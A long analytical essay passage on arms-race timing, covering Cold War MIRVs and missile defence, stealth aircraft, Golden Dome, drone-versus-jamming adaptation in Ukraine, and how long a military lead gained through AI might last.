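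Long lead times made it reasonable, up to a point, for planners to start work on an answer before they had evidence of a rival's new weapon. If a country waits for warning and its answer takes longer to field than the rival's weapon takes to enter service, it has no answer for the difference between the two. McNamara thought that the United States could count on no more than two years' warning of Soviet MIRVs. America's own MIRVs took about five and a half years from decision to deployment. With two years' warning, an answer that took as long would arrive about three and a half years late.

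Secrecy made rival weapons harder to assess, because satellites could count launchers but couldn't measure how fast a missile accelerated or how well a radar tracked. Planners also feared leaving a real threat unanswered far more than building against one that didn't exist. If the chance that the threat is real is *p*, the harm from having no answer is *H* and the answer costs *C*, building is worthwhile whenever *pH* is greater than *C*. The Minuteman III programme cost around $12 billion, but losing the ability to deter a nuclear attack would have been so much worse that even a small *p* seemed to justify it. This calculation leaves out the rival's reaction. Once the Soviets also had MIRVs, America's own missiles were in more danger than before, and the calculation should have included that danger.

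### Reaction, politics or momentum

McNamara believed that each side built weapons in response to the other's. In December 1966, according to the State Department's *Draft Notes of Meeting*, he told President Johnson it was "inconceivable" that the Soviets would not respond to an American missile defence. He calculated that if the Soviets thought being able to kill 22 million Americans was enough to deter an attack, they could offset every four dollars of American defences by spending one. If they wanted to be able to kill 66 million, they would have to spend $1.67 for every American dollar. Even on McNamara's own figures, the Soviet reaction depended on how much damage Soviet leaders thought they needed to threaten.

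In a September 1967 speech, McNamara described an "action-reaction phenomenon", in which each side builds weapons in response to the other's. Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) calls the speech "deeply conflicted" because he used it both to attack the arms race and to announce a limited missile defence against China. Time's *Defense* quoted a different phrase from the speech, about the "mad momentum" of new weapons. That phrase implies a different explanation, that engineers and the armed services produce weapons because they can and look for a threat afterwards.

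There is good evidence that momentum helped drive the development of multiple warheads. The key inventions came in 1962, two years before anyone saw the Tallinn sites. Weapons laboratories had made hydrogen bombs small enough to fit several on a Minuteman, and rocket engineers had built upper stages that could put several satellites into different orbits, nearly the same job as sending warheads to different targets. Planners also wanted more warheads because their list of Soviet targets was growing.

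Each service's view of the Tallinn system also matched its interests suspiciously well. The Air Force, whose missiles would have to get past it, saw the greatest danger. The Army wanted to build an American missile defence and thought the Soviets might have one. Navy submarines would fire from directions the system didn't face, and the Navy's intelligence chief dismissed the threat in one sentence. A CIA officer pointed out this pattern at the time, though he acknowledged that the Air Force also had a duty to worry.

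Soviet multiple warheads are harder to explain as a reaction to missile defences. Buchonnet (1976), in *MIRV*, wondered why the Soviets were paying for them when neither the United States nor China had extensive defences to overcome. The Soviets may have been copying the Americans or seeking to threaten American missile silos. Podvig (2013) used Soviet documents to study the response to Star Wars, President Reagan's missile defence programme of the 1980s. He found no single Soviet view of the programme, and policy came out of bargaining among the military, the defence industry and the political leadership.

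The two explanations are more compatible than their supporters tend to admit. American engineers would probably have produced MIRVs eventually without the Tallinn sites. The fear of Soviet defences seems to have persuaded the doubters, and it helps to explain why the programme moved so quickly and grew so large. But the United States did not hesitate in 1967 or 1972, when it should have if that fear had been the only cause.

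### Stealth, secrecy and four nights over Serbia

When a country hides a weapon, its rivals can't prepare a countermeasure designed specifically for it, as happened with stealth. The F-117 stealth aircraft first flew in 1981 and became operational in 1983, but the Pentagon did not admit that it existed until November 1988, when it released one blurred photograph. The aircraft flew its first combat mission over Panama in December 1989.

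The secrecy was never complete, since the Pentagon had announced in 1980 that it was working on stealth and the physics had been published. But rivals lacked the aircraft's shape and a measurement of how much radar energy it reflected, so for at least five years they could not test their radars against a realistic model. Even afterwards they had to guess at its performance. A radar's range varies with the fourth root of the target's reflection. If an aircraft's reflection is cut to a thousandth, a radar that would have detected it at 400 kilometres detects it at about 70. A rival that misjudges the reflection by a factor of ten will misjudge the range by a factor of 1.8, which could decide whether its radar coverage has gaps.

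F-117s flew about 1,300 missions in the 1991 Gulf War without a loss. On 27 March 1999, the fourth night of NATO's air campaign, a Serbian battery shot one down. The missile was a Soviet design from the early 1960s, and the battery first found the aircraft with an old radar that used waves more than a metre long. A stealth aircraft's shape hides it less well from such long waves, but they give its position too roughly to guide a missile. By most accounts, the crew made up for this with good tactics, switching on their guidance radar for only seconds at a time and moving often, and the F-117s' predictable routes also helped them.

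The Serbs shot down an F-117 more than fifteen years after the aircraft entered service, though as competent defenders they needed only four nights of fighting it to do so. They did not have to invent anything, but their method was not a full countermeasure, since NATO kept using the aircraft and they never shot down another.

Counter-stealth equipment has improved since then, though most of the evidence comes from manufacturers. Passive radar, for example, transmits nothing and instead picks up television or mobile-phone signals bouncing off an aircraft. Stealth shaping mostly deflects radar waves away from the transmitter, and a passive receiver may be in their path. *Hensoldt unveils a deployable package of its Twinvis passive radar* (Höller, 2023) describes a German system whose maker promises that it can detect stealth aircraft. *UK passive radar hunts drones without transmitting a single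 signal* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a system BAE Systems introduced in November 2026 fits inside an ordinary SUV and costs a tenth of the usual price. If that price is right, armies could afford many more receivers, which would matter more than a slight improvement in each one.

Researchers are also using AI to detect stealth aircraft. *Chinese Researchers Develop AI System to Track F-22 and F-35 Heat Signatures* (2026) describes software that recognizes a stealth fighter by the heat of its engines and skin and tells it apart from flares. In laboratory tests on simulated targets, it was right more than 90 percent of the time. The researchers can't check the simulation against a real F-22, so they have the same difficulty as the analysts who looked at empty launch sites in 1964.

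The war with Iran tested stealth in combat. In March 2026 Iranian fire damaged an F-35, which managed to land. American officials described only an emergency landing until September, when, PressTV's *Pentagon finally admits Iran struck US F-35 fighter jet* (2026) reports, the Pentagon's inspector general confirmed the hit. 李 (2026), in *史上頭一次五代機被擊落?*, writes that Iran's video shows a camera-based system tracking the aircraft, and that the Congressional Budget Office counts an F-35 among American losses. A camera can follow an aircraft once someone has found it, but the video doesn't show how Iran found this one, which other air forces would most like to know.

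### Golden Dome and the weapons meant to beat it

The United States left the 1972 treaty in 2002 to build a defence against countries such as North Korea. In March 2018 President Putin presented several new weapons as Russia's answer, including Avangard, a hypersonic glide vehicle. Ordinary long-range missiles are just as fast, but their warheads follow a predictable arc through space. A glider flies lower, so radars detect it later, and it can turn, which makes it hard to predict where to intercept it. The United States then had 44 long-range interceptors, and Russia had more than 1,400 warheads deployed on missiles and bombers, so Avangard, like MIRVs, was useful mainly against a defence that might exist one day. By most accounts Soviet engineers had begun work on such gliders in the 1980s, with Star Wars in mind.

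That larger defence is now an official American aim. President Trump's order of January 2025 called for a shield against attacks of every kind, including those from Russia and China. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, described a narrower plan in September. The first stage, due in 2028, would combine existing systems to stop attacks by smaller states or a surprise strike on American leaders. The second, due in 2035, would add new technology. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over twenty years for everything in the order. The Pentagon has refused to brief the office on the design.

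The most ambitious part of Golden Dome would put interceptors in orbit. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests, and flight tests begin in 2027. Scoles (2026) stresses in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* that no such constellation yet exists. It would have to be large because satellites in low orbit keep moving, so only a few are close enough to intercept a missile when it takes off. If one in 500 is in range, stopping ten missiles launched together takes 5,000 interceptors, and the attacker could still get missiles through by launching twenty.

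A Russian or Chinese planner therefore has to choose between the general's modest description and the president's order, without seeing the design. The American experience with the Tallinn system suggests that the planner will prepare for the more ambitious system in the order. In public, both governments already treat the American system as aimed at them. They condemned it jointly in May 2025, and in October 2026, according to Вести.ru's *МИД*, a Russian diplomat told the United Nations that it was evidence of aggressive American intentions in space.

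It is harder to name anything that China or Russia has built because of Golden Dome. China was already digging hundreds of new missile silos by 2021, when it also tested a glider that flew partly around the world. Russia tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo in October 2025, after Trump's order, but Putin had unveiled both in 2018. The two countries either anticipated Golden Dome by several years or had other reasons, and probably both. No treaty now limits any of the three arsenals. Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that they set no date for it and made no arms-control commitments.

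### Would AI let states wait for evidence?

Faster design could remove the best excuse for building countermeasures to weapons an adversary doesn't have. The American MIRV programme took about 45 months from the decision to the first test and another 22 to deployment. If AI had made everything before the first test ten times faster, a generous assumption, the whole programme would have taken a little over two years. The United States could then have waited for the CIA's assessment of August 1967 and, if it was alarming, still have deployed MIRVs by the end of 1969, earlier than it actually did. Because the assessment was in fact reassuring, waiting might have saved the $12 billion.

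Waiting also helps because early countermeasures go out of date. According to the Pentagon's 1966 draft, the Army wanted to spend $13–14 billion on a missile defence in 1959. If it had, most of the equipment would have needed replacing almost as soon as it worked.

But the rival's engineers would have AI too. If it shortened *L* and *W* by the same factor, the gap between them would shrink but never close. Construction and flight testing usually reveal a new weapon, and AI speeds those up least, so warning times may shrink less than design times, which would favour waiting. The exception is a weapon whose makers rely on simulation and skip most of the flight tests. A treaty banning flight tests, like the one the United States could have had on MIRVs, would also be much less effective against such a weapon.

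AI might have caught the mistake about the wings in less than the eighteen months the CIA took. But it could not have supplied missing data, and as late as the mid-1970s American intelligence had no recording of the signals that the Tallinn system's radars would use to guide a missile to its target.

The history gives a stronger reason for doubt. American leaders had reassuring evidence three years before they deployed MIRVs, but they went ahead, and they kept deploying them even after a treaty against missile defences was in place. They did not lack time. A government like that would probably use faster design to prepare for more threats, especially if its wargames could generate thousands of plausible ones. If each design cost a tenth as much, the same budget would cover ten times as many imagined weapons.

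Much of the work on countermeasures would be harmless if it stayed on a computer, where rivals couldn't see it and it couldn't hurt them. Once a state tests or builds a countermeasure, the other side has something real to respond to. AI could make it safer to stop at the design, since a state with a finished design needs less time to build the weapon later. But the armed services and their contractors would have to accept a design in place of a weapon, and they showed no sign of wanting to in the case of MIRVs.

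## Drones and jamming in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have been changing their drones, and their defenses against each other's, since the full-scale invasion of February 2022. Soldiers give interviews, radio experts post photographs of wreckage and both sides film their attacks, so outsiders can date many of these changes. The dates usually mark when somebody first noticed a device, perhaps weeks after its first use, and most come from the Ukrainian side.

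Two weapons have especially well-documented histories. The first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small flying bomb, usually with four rotors, that a pilot steers using video goggles. The Shahed is a much larger Iranian-designed drone that Russia launches at cities and power stations hundreds of kilometres away.

### Attack drones and jammers at the front

An FPV drone depends on two radio links, one carrying the pilot's commands to the drone and the other carrying video back. A jammer can attack either one. Like radar signals, the signals on these links weaken with the square of the distance, which helps a jammer that is closer to the drone than the pilot is. If the pilot is ten kilometres from the drone, the jammer is 500 metres from it, and their transmitters are equally powerful, the jammer's noise is 400 times as strong as the pilot's commands when it reaches the drone.

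The simplest way to avoid jamming is to change frequency. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, reports that in 2023 most drones took commands at around 868 or 915 megahertz. During 2024 and 2025, crews began using frequencies between about 300 and 1,200 megahertz. Jamming units then needed far more equipment to protect the same stretch of front, and they still leave gaps.

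Ukrainian programmers made a bigger change in spring 2024, when small teams rewrote free civilian software for drone radios (Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler, *Speed and Risk*, 2026). The new versions encrypted commands, let a drone switch channels when it encountered interference, and ran on the cheap parts soldiers already used. Russian jammers had been bringing down large numbers of FPV drones by attacking the command link. When that stopped working, the Russians started jamming the video link. Ukrainian makers moved some of the video to frequencies crowded with satellite signals and sold relay drones that kept the pilot's receiver away from the jamming, but video jamming remains a problem.

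Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming altogether because their commands and video travel through a thin glass fibre that unreels as they fly. The Ukrainian radio expert Serhii Beskrestnov documented Russian drones of this type on 7 March 2024, and according to Molloy the Ukrainians had copied them a week later. That is faster than any response in the wartime cases described earlier. But Black (2025), in *Russian Drone Warfare*, cites a Kyiv Independent report from May 2025 that Ukraine was still racing to catch up. By these accounts, Ukraine responded in a week if a working copy counts as a response, but needed more than fourteen months to catch up with Russia.

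Getting enough affordable fibre was harder than coming up with the idea of a fibre-optic drone. One Ukrainian engineer told Molloy that his company had built one in 2022, when 500 metres of fibre cost $1,000. Both sides bought their fibre in China, where manufacturers began producing enough of it only in 2024 and 2025.

Drones controlled through an optical fibre can't be jammed, so soldiers have to stop them physically. In the Kursk region, the drones had to fly slowly to keep their fibres from catching on trees, and Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* (Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn) describes the nets that Ukraine hangs along important supply roads. It also describes drones that get around jamming by finishing the attack by themselves. With Ukraine's TFL-1, a person chooses the target, and the drone keeps flying towards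 it if the link fails. The shift to automatic guidance is hard to date because makers added it gradually.

Drones also began attacking other drones. In Breaking Defense's *'They're also learning'* (2023), the Ukrainian reserve officer Iaroslav Kalinin says FPV drones were already bringing down larger Russian ones in late 2023. Molloy dates the first such success against a fixed-wing drone to February 2024. The Lowy Institute reports that Russia responded by flying its drones higher, repainting them to be harder to spot and fitting them with devices that detect interceptors. The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025) dates the first of these detectors to late 2024. By September 2025, Russia was mass-producing a reconnaissance drone that dodged automatically when an interceptor approached.

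### Shaheds, interceptors and jet engines

Russia received its first Shahed drones in mid-August 2022, and on 13 September Ukrainian forces recovered one near Kupiansk. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* traces how Russia, which calls the drone the Geran, changed the design. The early version was noisy and flew at only about 185 kilometres an hour, so mobile Ukrainian teams, typically machine-gunners on pickup trucks, could shoot at it. Russia began flying the drones above the guns' range and sending cheap decoys with them.

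Ukraine also jammed the satellite signals that the drones used to navigate. Russia responded with antennas made of several elements, which can cancel interference. An antenna with *n* elements can resist *n* − 1 sources of jamming. Gerans had four-element antennas in 2023, circular eight-element ones by January 2025 and sixteen-element ones by March. A new sixteen-element layout appeared about three months later.

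The side that had just made a change did not always gain an advantage. Ukraine's monthly interception rate rose from 77 percent in February 2024 to 97 percent in May. In what appears to be an internal technical document, Russian engineers blamed the rise on a badly arranged antenna. The arrangement they recommended was in use by January 2025, eight months after the peak.

Other changes took longer to spread. In November 2023 a Geran came down with a mobile-phone modem and a power bank taped to its tail, apparently so that it could report its position through Ukraine's phone network. Russia had a standard version by early 2025 and had fitted it to almost every Geran by that June, nineteen months after the first sighting. In the summer of 2025 Russia introduced radios that let the drones relay signals to one another, so an operator in Russia could watch live video and choose a new target. It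 had put them on all versions by early 2026.

Ukraine's main new defence was the interceptor drone. Each costs $1,000 to $5,000, compared with about $35,000 for a Russian Geran drone and up to millions of dollars for an air-defence missile. Ukraine made 100,000 interceptors in 2025 and was supplying 1,500 a day early in 2026. One Ukrainian brigade says they now bring down a third of the Russian air targets destroyed over the country. Molloy puts the interception rate for Shahed-type drones at 92 percent in May 2026.

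Russia then made its drones faster. It was using an Iranian-built jet version by January 2024 and later built its own, but the original airframe was too weak for the speed. In 2026 it introduced the Geran-4 and Geran-5 with new airframes. Culverwell (2026), in *Ukraine tests interceptors to down Russian jet-powered Shaheds*, cites an estimate that Russia launched 1,500 jet drones in July and 2,500 in August, before the month was over. Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, reports that the higher speed could cut a gun team's time to react from about a minute to six seconds.

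Ukraine had field-tested four possible interceptors by 29 August, and one of them was close to mass production in late September. On 30 September, the air force reported shooting down 84 percent of Russia's jet Shahed drones, its best result up to then (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones*, 2026). But a third of the jet drones got through in October (Katola, *From laser to F-16 cannon*, 2026). In one week in late November, Ukraine intercepted 77 percent of the jet drones and 91 percent of the slower ones (Vivdych, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, 2026), so a jet was still about two and a half times as likely to get through.

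These percentages are rough. The November figures imply that Russia launched about 1,100 jet drones in a week, but *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026), an independent analyst's weekly survey, counts only 917 attack drones of all kinds for what must be nearly the same week.

Counting from July, when jet drones were already arriving in large numbers, Ukraine took about four and a half months to reach 77 percent, compared with a median of four months in the wartime cases described earlier. Ukraine relied partly on weapons it already had, including F-16 and Mirage fighters (Murdoch, 2026, *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones*). The contest continues, and the newest Russian model may reach 1,000 kilometres an hour, according to Mukhina (2026, *Russia's first Shaheds flew at about 185 km/h*).

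### What the published cycle times measure

Estimates of how fast this war's technology changes range from days to seven months, but the figures measure different things. Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* (2025) is the source of the common figure that Russia trails Ukraine by three to six months. CEPA quotes another figure, from Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian drones at the research organisation CNA.

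| Published figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 8 weeks | Time before a system needs its next update, late 2023 | Breaking Defense |
| 7 months in 2022, 4 to 6 weeks by early 2025 | Time before something newer replaces a new technology | The Strategist |
| 2 weeks to 3 months | Time to develop new drones and defences, mid-2025 | CEPA |
| 4 to 6 weeks | Time for a major change to a Ukrainian long-range drone | Molloy |
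| 6 months on average | Time for experience at the front to improve a design | Schwennesen and colleagues |
| 3 to 6 months | Delay between a Ukrainian change and a similar Russian one | Defense.info |

The eight-week figure comes from Blythe Crawford, a British air force officer, who told a conference that anyone producing version 1.1 of a system had eight weeks before version 1.2. Kalinin said at the same event that everything in his presentation would be obsolete within two months. Both were describing how often equipment needs updating, not how long the enemy takes to respond. Two armies could each release an update every eight weeks and still need six months to solve a particular problem.

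The estimate of three to six months is weaker. The article is unsigned, and it also claims that by 2024–25 Russia could counter a Ukrainian innovation in two or three days. It describes Russia's fibre-optic drones as a reaction to Ukraine's, then says the Russians moved first. The shorter figure may refer to retuning a jammer and the longer one to copying a device, but the article doesn't explain the difference. The Strategist gives no source for its service-life figures either, and some components last much longer. The Geran, for example, has carried some kind of modem since 2023.

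The figures are easier to reconcile if we separate changes to settings, components and classes of weapon. A crew or programmer can change a radio setting in days or weeks. A new component usually takes months. New versions of the Geran's antennas appeared every two or three months in early 2025, but the modem took nineteen months to become standard. A new class of weapon has taken about two years. Ukrainian soldiers were bringing down drones with other drones by early 2024, and interceptor drones became a main part of the country's air defence in 2025 and 2026. Russia took at least two years to go from the first jet-powered Shahed to a jet drone with a suitable airframe.

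Two years is still much shorter than the eleven years that major American weapons take. But an interceptor drone is far simpler than a fighter or a nuclear missile, and its makers don't have to show that it will still work in thirty years.

### Why the changes come so quickly

Most of the parts already exist. The standard Geran modem unit consists of two Chinese modems and a Raspberry Pi, a tiny computer popular with hobbyists. Engineers on both sides can order the same parts. When they want a better camera or radio, they can usually buy one, so they skip much of the research and nearly all the work of setting up a factory.

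The drones also don't last long. Ukraine used more than 200,000 a month in 2025, so an improvement made in the factory could reach the front within weeks as crews used up the older ones. A navy, by contrast, has to install a better radar on ships it will keep for decades.

Soldiers talk directly to the people who make their equipment, often through relatives, friends or group chats. Schwennesen and colleagues visited a Ukrainian strike unit's workshop and found that the engineers and the operators were often the same people. If a new radio fails against a Russian jammer, its designer may find out the same day, while the designer of an American jammer may wait years for a realistic test.

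Each side also gets a steady supply of the other's equipment. Ukrainian analysts identify new Geran parts from wreckage, and the Russians have recovered Ukraine's radio software and tried to adapt it for their own use. According to the Lowy Institute, Russia also studies Ukrainian interceptors through the videos that Ukrainian units post online. In 1940–45, by contrast, each side sometimes waited months for an enemy aircraft to land in its territory by mistake.

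Finally, both sides tolerate failure. In September 2024 a Geran came down with a Starlink satellite terminal on board. The terminals never became standard equipment, but Russia lost little more than one drone and one terminal by trying the idea. Engineers can run many such experiments if the weapon is cheap and has no pilot.

### What the speed costs

By 2025 more than 500 Ukrainian companies were making FPV drones. The variety helped soldiers find something that worked, but The Strategist and Molloy both call the result a "zoo" of systems that don't work together. One soldier told Molloy that a single brigade was using fourteen interceptors. Troops at the front do much of the work of configuring all this equipment, finding spare parts and training people to use it.

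Short product lives also make mass production harder. Suppose a design works for eight weeks before the enemy finds a countermeasure, and a factory needs six weeks to switch to it. The factory then produces useful drones for only two weeks. It may do better to make an older design that works less well but stays useful for longer.

Schwennesen and colleagues judge that Russia innovates more slowly than Ukraine but can make a proven system in far greater numbers. Russia did this with fibre-optic drones, and by September 2025 it could produce up to 2,700 Shaheds a month. *Credit to the Russians, they know how to scale* (Mukhina, 2026) takes its title from a Ukrainian military spokesperson, who was discussing interceptors that had tested well but that Ukraine still had to mass-produce.

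Central control has also made Russia miss opportunities. In 2023 a small Russian company developed an encrypted radio for drones, before Ukraine's version was in wide use. Procurement officials ridiculed it and kept buying drones with ordinary civilian radios, which the Ukrainians learned to disable. Bureaucracy has slowed Ukraine too. A charity that supplies technology to the army invented a mobile repair workshop for drones in early 2023, then waited nine months for a certificate, although the charity had written the certification criteria.

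### How much AI has contributed

Drones in Ukraine use AI to recognize and follow targets, and commanders use it to combine information from many sensors. The Hudson Institute's Can Kasapoglu describes AI's role in networks that link weapons, sensors, software and people. Neither use makes weapons development faster. A drone with automatic guidance may hit more often, but its engineers could have spent just as long designing it.

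There is little direct evidence about the use of AI in the development work itself. Schwennesen and colleagues report that operators, engineers and technicians increasingly turn to AI language tools when they can't get components to work together. The Russian freelancers who developed drone-swarm software with Claude are another example. Programmers have little reason to announce that a model helped them, so actual use is probably much wider than these examples suggest.

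AI is unlikely to have created the fast cycle, given the timing. Crawford gave the eight-week figure in late 2023, when language models could write short programs but were poor at completing engineering work on their own. By The Strategist's figures, the life of a new technology had already fallen from seven months in 2022 to five or six in 2023. If AI had since made a large difference, the cycle should have been noticeably faster by 2026, but Schwennesen and colleagues gave an average of six months that year, and Ukraine still needed months to deal with jet drones. These figures measure different things, so they can't rule out a moderate effect.

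The pace in Ukraine is poor evidence for premise 1, that AI shortens research, design and testing, although people sometimes present the war as a preview of what AI will do to arms races. Most of the speed came from cheap parts and immediate testing against a real enemy, and AI can't provide that kind of testing to engineers in peacetime. None of this refutes the premise, because nobody has compared similar teams with and without AI.

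The war also shows that AI would have more room to speed up software changes than mass production. Ukraine copied the fibre-optic drone in a week, then spent more than a year trying to match Russia's numbers. By the speed-up formula, even instant design would have shortened that response by less than 2 percent. Programming may be most of the work in changing radio software, however, and good AI agents could plausibly cut such a change from weeks to days. They might also help engineers identify the parts in a wreck or work out why a drone lost its signal. The gap between the fastest and slowest changes would then grow, with radios adapting daily while new airframes still took two years.

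### What the quick turnover did to the front

In October 2025 Russia started using vehicles again on a battlefield full of drones by waiting for fog, which blinded the ordinary cameras on most Ukrainian drones. In early November Russian armoured columns broke into Pokrovsk in thick fog and hastened the collapse of the city's defences. Ukraine then fitted many of its drones with thermal cameras, which detect heat and can see through fog. CEPA credits the cameras with ending the Russian advantage. Russian gains fell from about 70 square kilometres a day at the start of December to about 10 by the end of the year, although heavy losses may also have slowed the advance.

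Russia kept some of what it gained. A year later the fighting had moved to Dobropillia, roughly 20 kilometres beyond Pokrovsk. But even if Russia had advanced at its peak December rate for eight weeks, it would have taken about 3,900 square kilometres, less than 1 percent of Ukraine.

Ukraine began its own run of successes in February 2026, when it retook about 200 square kilometres in five days. Horowitz and colleagues attribute this largely to the greater number of drones, along with strikes on Russian radars, jammers and supply routes. Other accounts give much of the credit to SpaceX, which had just cut off the Starlink terminals that Russian units were using without permission. In June, Horowitz and colleagues saw "a narrow but real window of opportunity" for Ukraine.

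By late November that window had produced only small gains on land. Jomini of the West recorded a sixth consecutive week of net Russian losses in the Donbas, the eastern region where Russia has concentrated its attacks. It judged that Russia's autumn offensive there had very likely run out of strength. Ukraine had gained about 61 square kilometres in the previous three weeks but none in the last one. Russia still held roughly a fifth of Ukraine.

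Better drones help defenders more than attackers. Drones can find and hit almost any large group of vehicles within 5 to 15 kilometres of the front line, so even the side with better drones has trouble advancing. Vivdych (2026), in *Russia steps up fixed-wing drone use near Lyman as ground freezes*, reports that Russian infantry were trying to slip through in groups of two to four. Such groups can find gaps in a defence, but they can't quickly occupy a region, and the enemy may have countered whatever let them through by the time reinforcements arrive.

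Ukraine's most durable gain came at sea. Explosive drone boats helped drive much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet from Sevastopol to Novorossiysk, farther from Ukraine's ports, and Ukraine has been able to keep exporting grain. Ukraine achieved this without occupying any territory. Russia could update its defences, but replacing a sunken warship would take longer than eight weeks.

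## How long a military lead gained through AI would last

In Ukraine, both sides could buy much the same parts and software, but a state with better AI than its rival might pull ahead in many kinds of weapon at once. How much that lead mattered would depend on its size and on how soon the rival obtained similar AI.

### Converting months of AI into years of research

Suppose one state gets AI that makes weapons research *m* times faster, and a rival that started level gets the same AI *L* months later. In those *L* months, the leader does *m* × *L* months of research at the old pace and the rival does *L*, so the gap is (*m* − 1) × *L* months. With a speed-up of 10, an AI lead of three months puts the leader 27 months ahead in weapons research at the old pace, and a lead of seven months puts it 63 months ahead.

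Neither lead would be unusually long. On average, the leading military powers have adopted new weapons five to ten years after the first adopter, and Germany took nearly three years to put its first answer to the Dreadnought into service. The Dreadnought put Britain ahead in only one type of ship, however, while better AI could help with missiles, aircraft and code-breaking at the same time.

Faster research speeds up a whole weapons programme much less than the research itself. The ten-year programme described earlier would run only about 1.6 times as fast. The table shows the most an AI lead could be worth in each case, measured at the old pace of progress.

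| AI lead | If everything goes 10 times faster | If the whole programme goes 1.6 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 5 months |
| 7 months | 5.8 years | 11 months |
| 2 years | 20 years | 3 years |

These figures measure how much better the leader's weapons would be, not how long they would stay better. Once the rival has the same AI, it can repeat the leader's work at the same speed, so it reaches each new weapon no more than *L* months after the leader did. If AI made everything a hundred times faster, a three-month lead would equal 25 years of progress at the old pace, but the leader would still have only three months to use it.

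Older leads would shrink too. A rival that is ten years behind in some technology could reach the leader's present level in one year if AI made all the work ten times faster, or in a little over six years at the slower rate in the table. This supports premise 3, that rivals will catch up sooner, provided they get the AI.

### The case for a decisive advantage

Some people think even a short lead would settle the contest for good. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine. In this view, AI takes over AI research, and a small lead grows until nobody can catch up. The leader then uses its AI to invent new weapons and automate their production. Eventually, it can disable its opponents easily and force them to stop their own AI programmes.

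Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of this argument in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers fitting a century of military progress into less than a decade. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, could be as decisive as the American technological lead over Iraq in 1991, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. If progress were ten times faster, a lead of one to three years would equal 10 to 30 years at the normal pace, so his numbers are roughly consistent. He adds that if AI improved fast enough, "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

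*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a more careful argument for a speed-up of that size. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the combined research effort of AI systems grows at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 percent. Once AI contributes as much as people do, total research effort will therefore grow far faster than it ever has.

Research progress grows more slowly than research effort, because the easy discoveries run out and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that making a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold by the end of the decade. Even their conservative projection is that it will grow ten-million-fold. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, which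 is still only a thousandth of the projected increase.

That allowance is a guess, though, and more thinking won't shorten a two-year endurance test. MacAskill and Moorhouse also reach their century of progress partly by averaging across fields. They point out that fast enough advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up for a lack of progress in medicine and particle physics. But advances in mathematics can't make up for an air force's lack of a reliable engine. A tenfold speed-up is therefore easier to believe for code-breaking or attack software than for aircraft.

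Fast progress alone would not make a military lead permanent. If the rival can take the same steps a few months later, the gap in weapons grows, but the rival stays only a few months behind. For the lead to last, the leader has to stay faster permanently, perhaps because it has more chips, or use its advantage to stop the rival.

Such forecasts also warrant caution for more general reasons. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* finds that American planners have tended to overestimate what new technology would do in the short term and underestimate it in the long term, partly because programme managers exaggerate to get funding. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of Aschenbrenner's predictions, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. This partly supports the early steps of the argument, but the last step depends on what governments would do.

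### What a technological lead did in 1991

Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army when the American-led coalition began its ground attack in February 1991, and Iraqi troops had had months to dig in. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He credits the coalition's guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, better reconnaissance and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

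Those 100 hours followed more than five weeks of bombing, and the armies differed in skill as well as equipment. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that Iraqi mistakes were essential to the explanation. Iraqi crews heaped loose sand in front of their tanks, which did not stop American shells and showed the gunners where to aim. Units often failed to post sentries far enough forward to warn of an attack. Many US Marines still had the M60A1, a 1960s tank without thermal sights, yet they also lost very few vehicles.

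Biddle argues that technology and skill increased each other's effect in the 1991 Gulf War. Thermal sights let American crews shoot first, and the first shot usually destroyed something because Iraqi positions were badly prepared. We therefore can't say what percentage of the victory was due to training. But if Biddle is right, the same technological lead would have achieved much less against an army that knew how to hide, dig in and keep watch. Serbia's air defenders showed this on a small scale in 1999, when they shot down an American F-117 stealth aircraft with an old missile.

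A lead of 20 or 30 years would still be a huge advantage against a competent army, and NATO did defeat Serbia in 1999. But neither Serbia nor Iraq had nuclear weapons.

### Using the lead before it runs out

According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it produced a sudden leap in military power and took away a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. The leap would have to be sudden because rivals could keep up with a gradual improvement.

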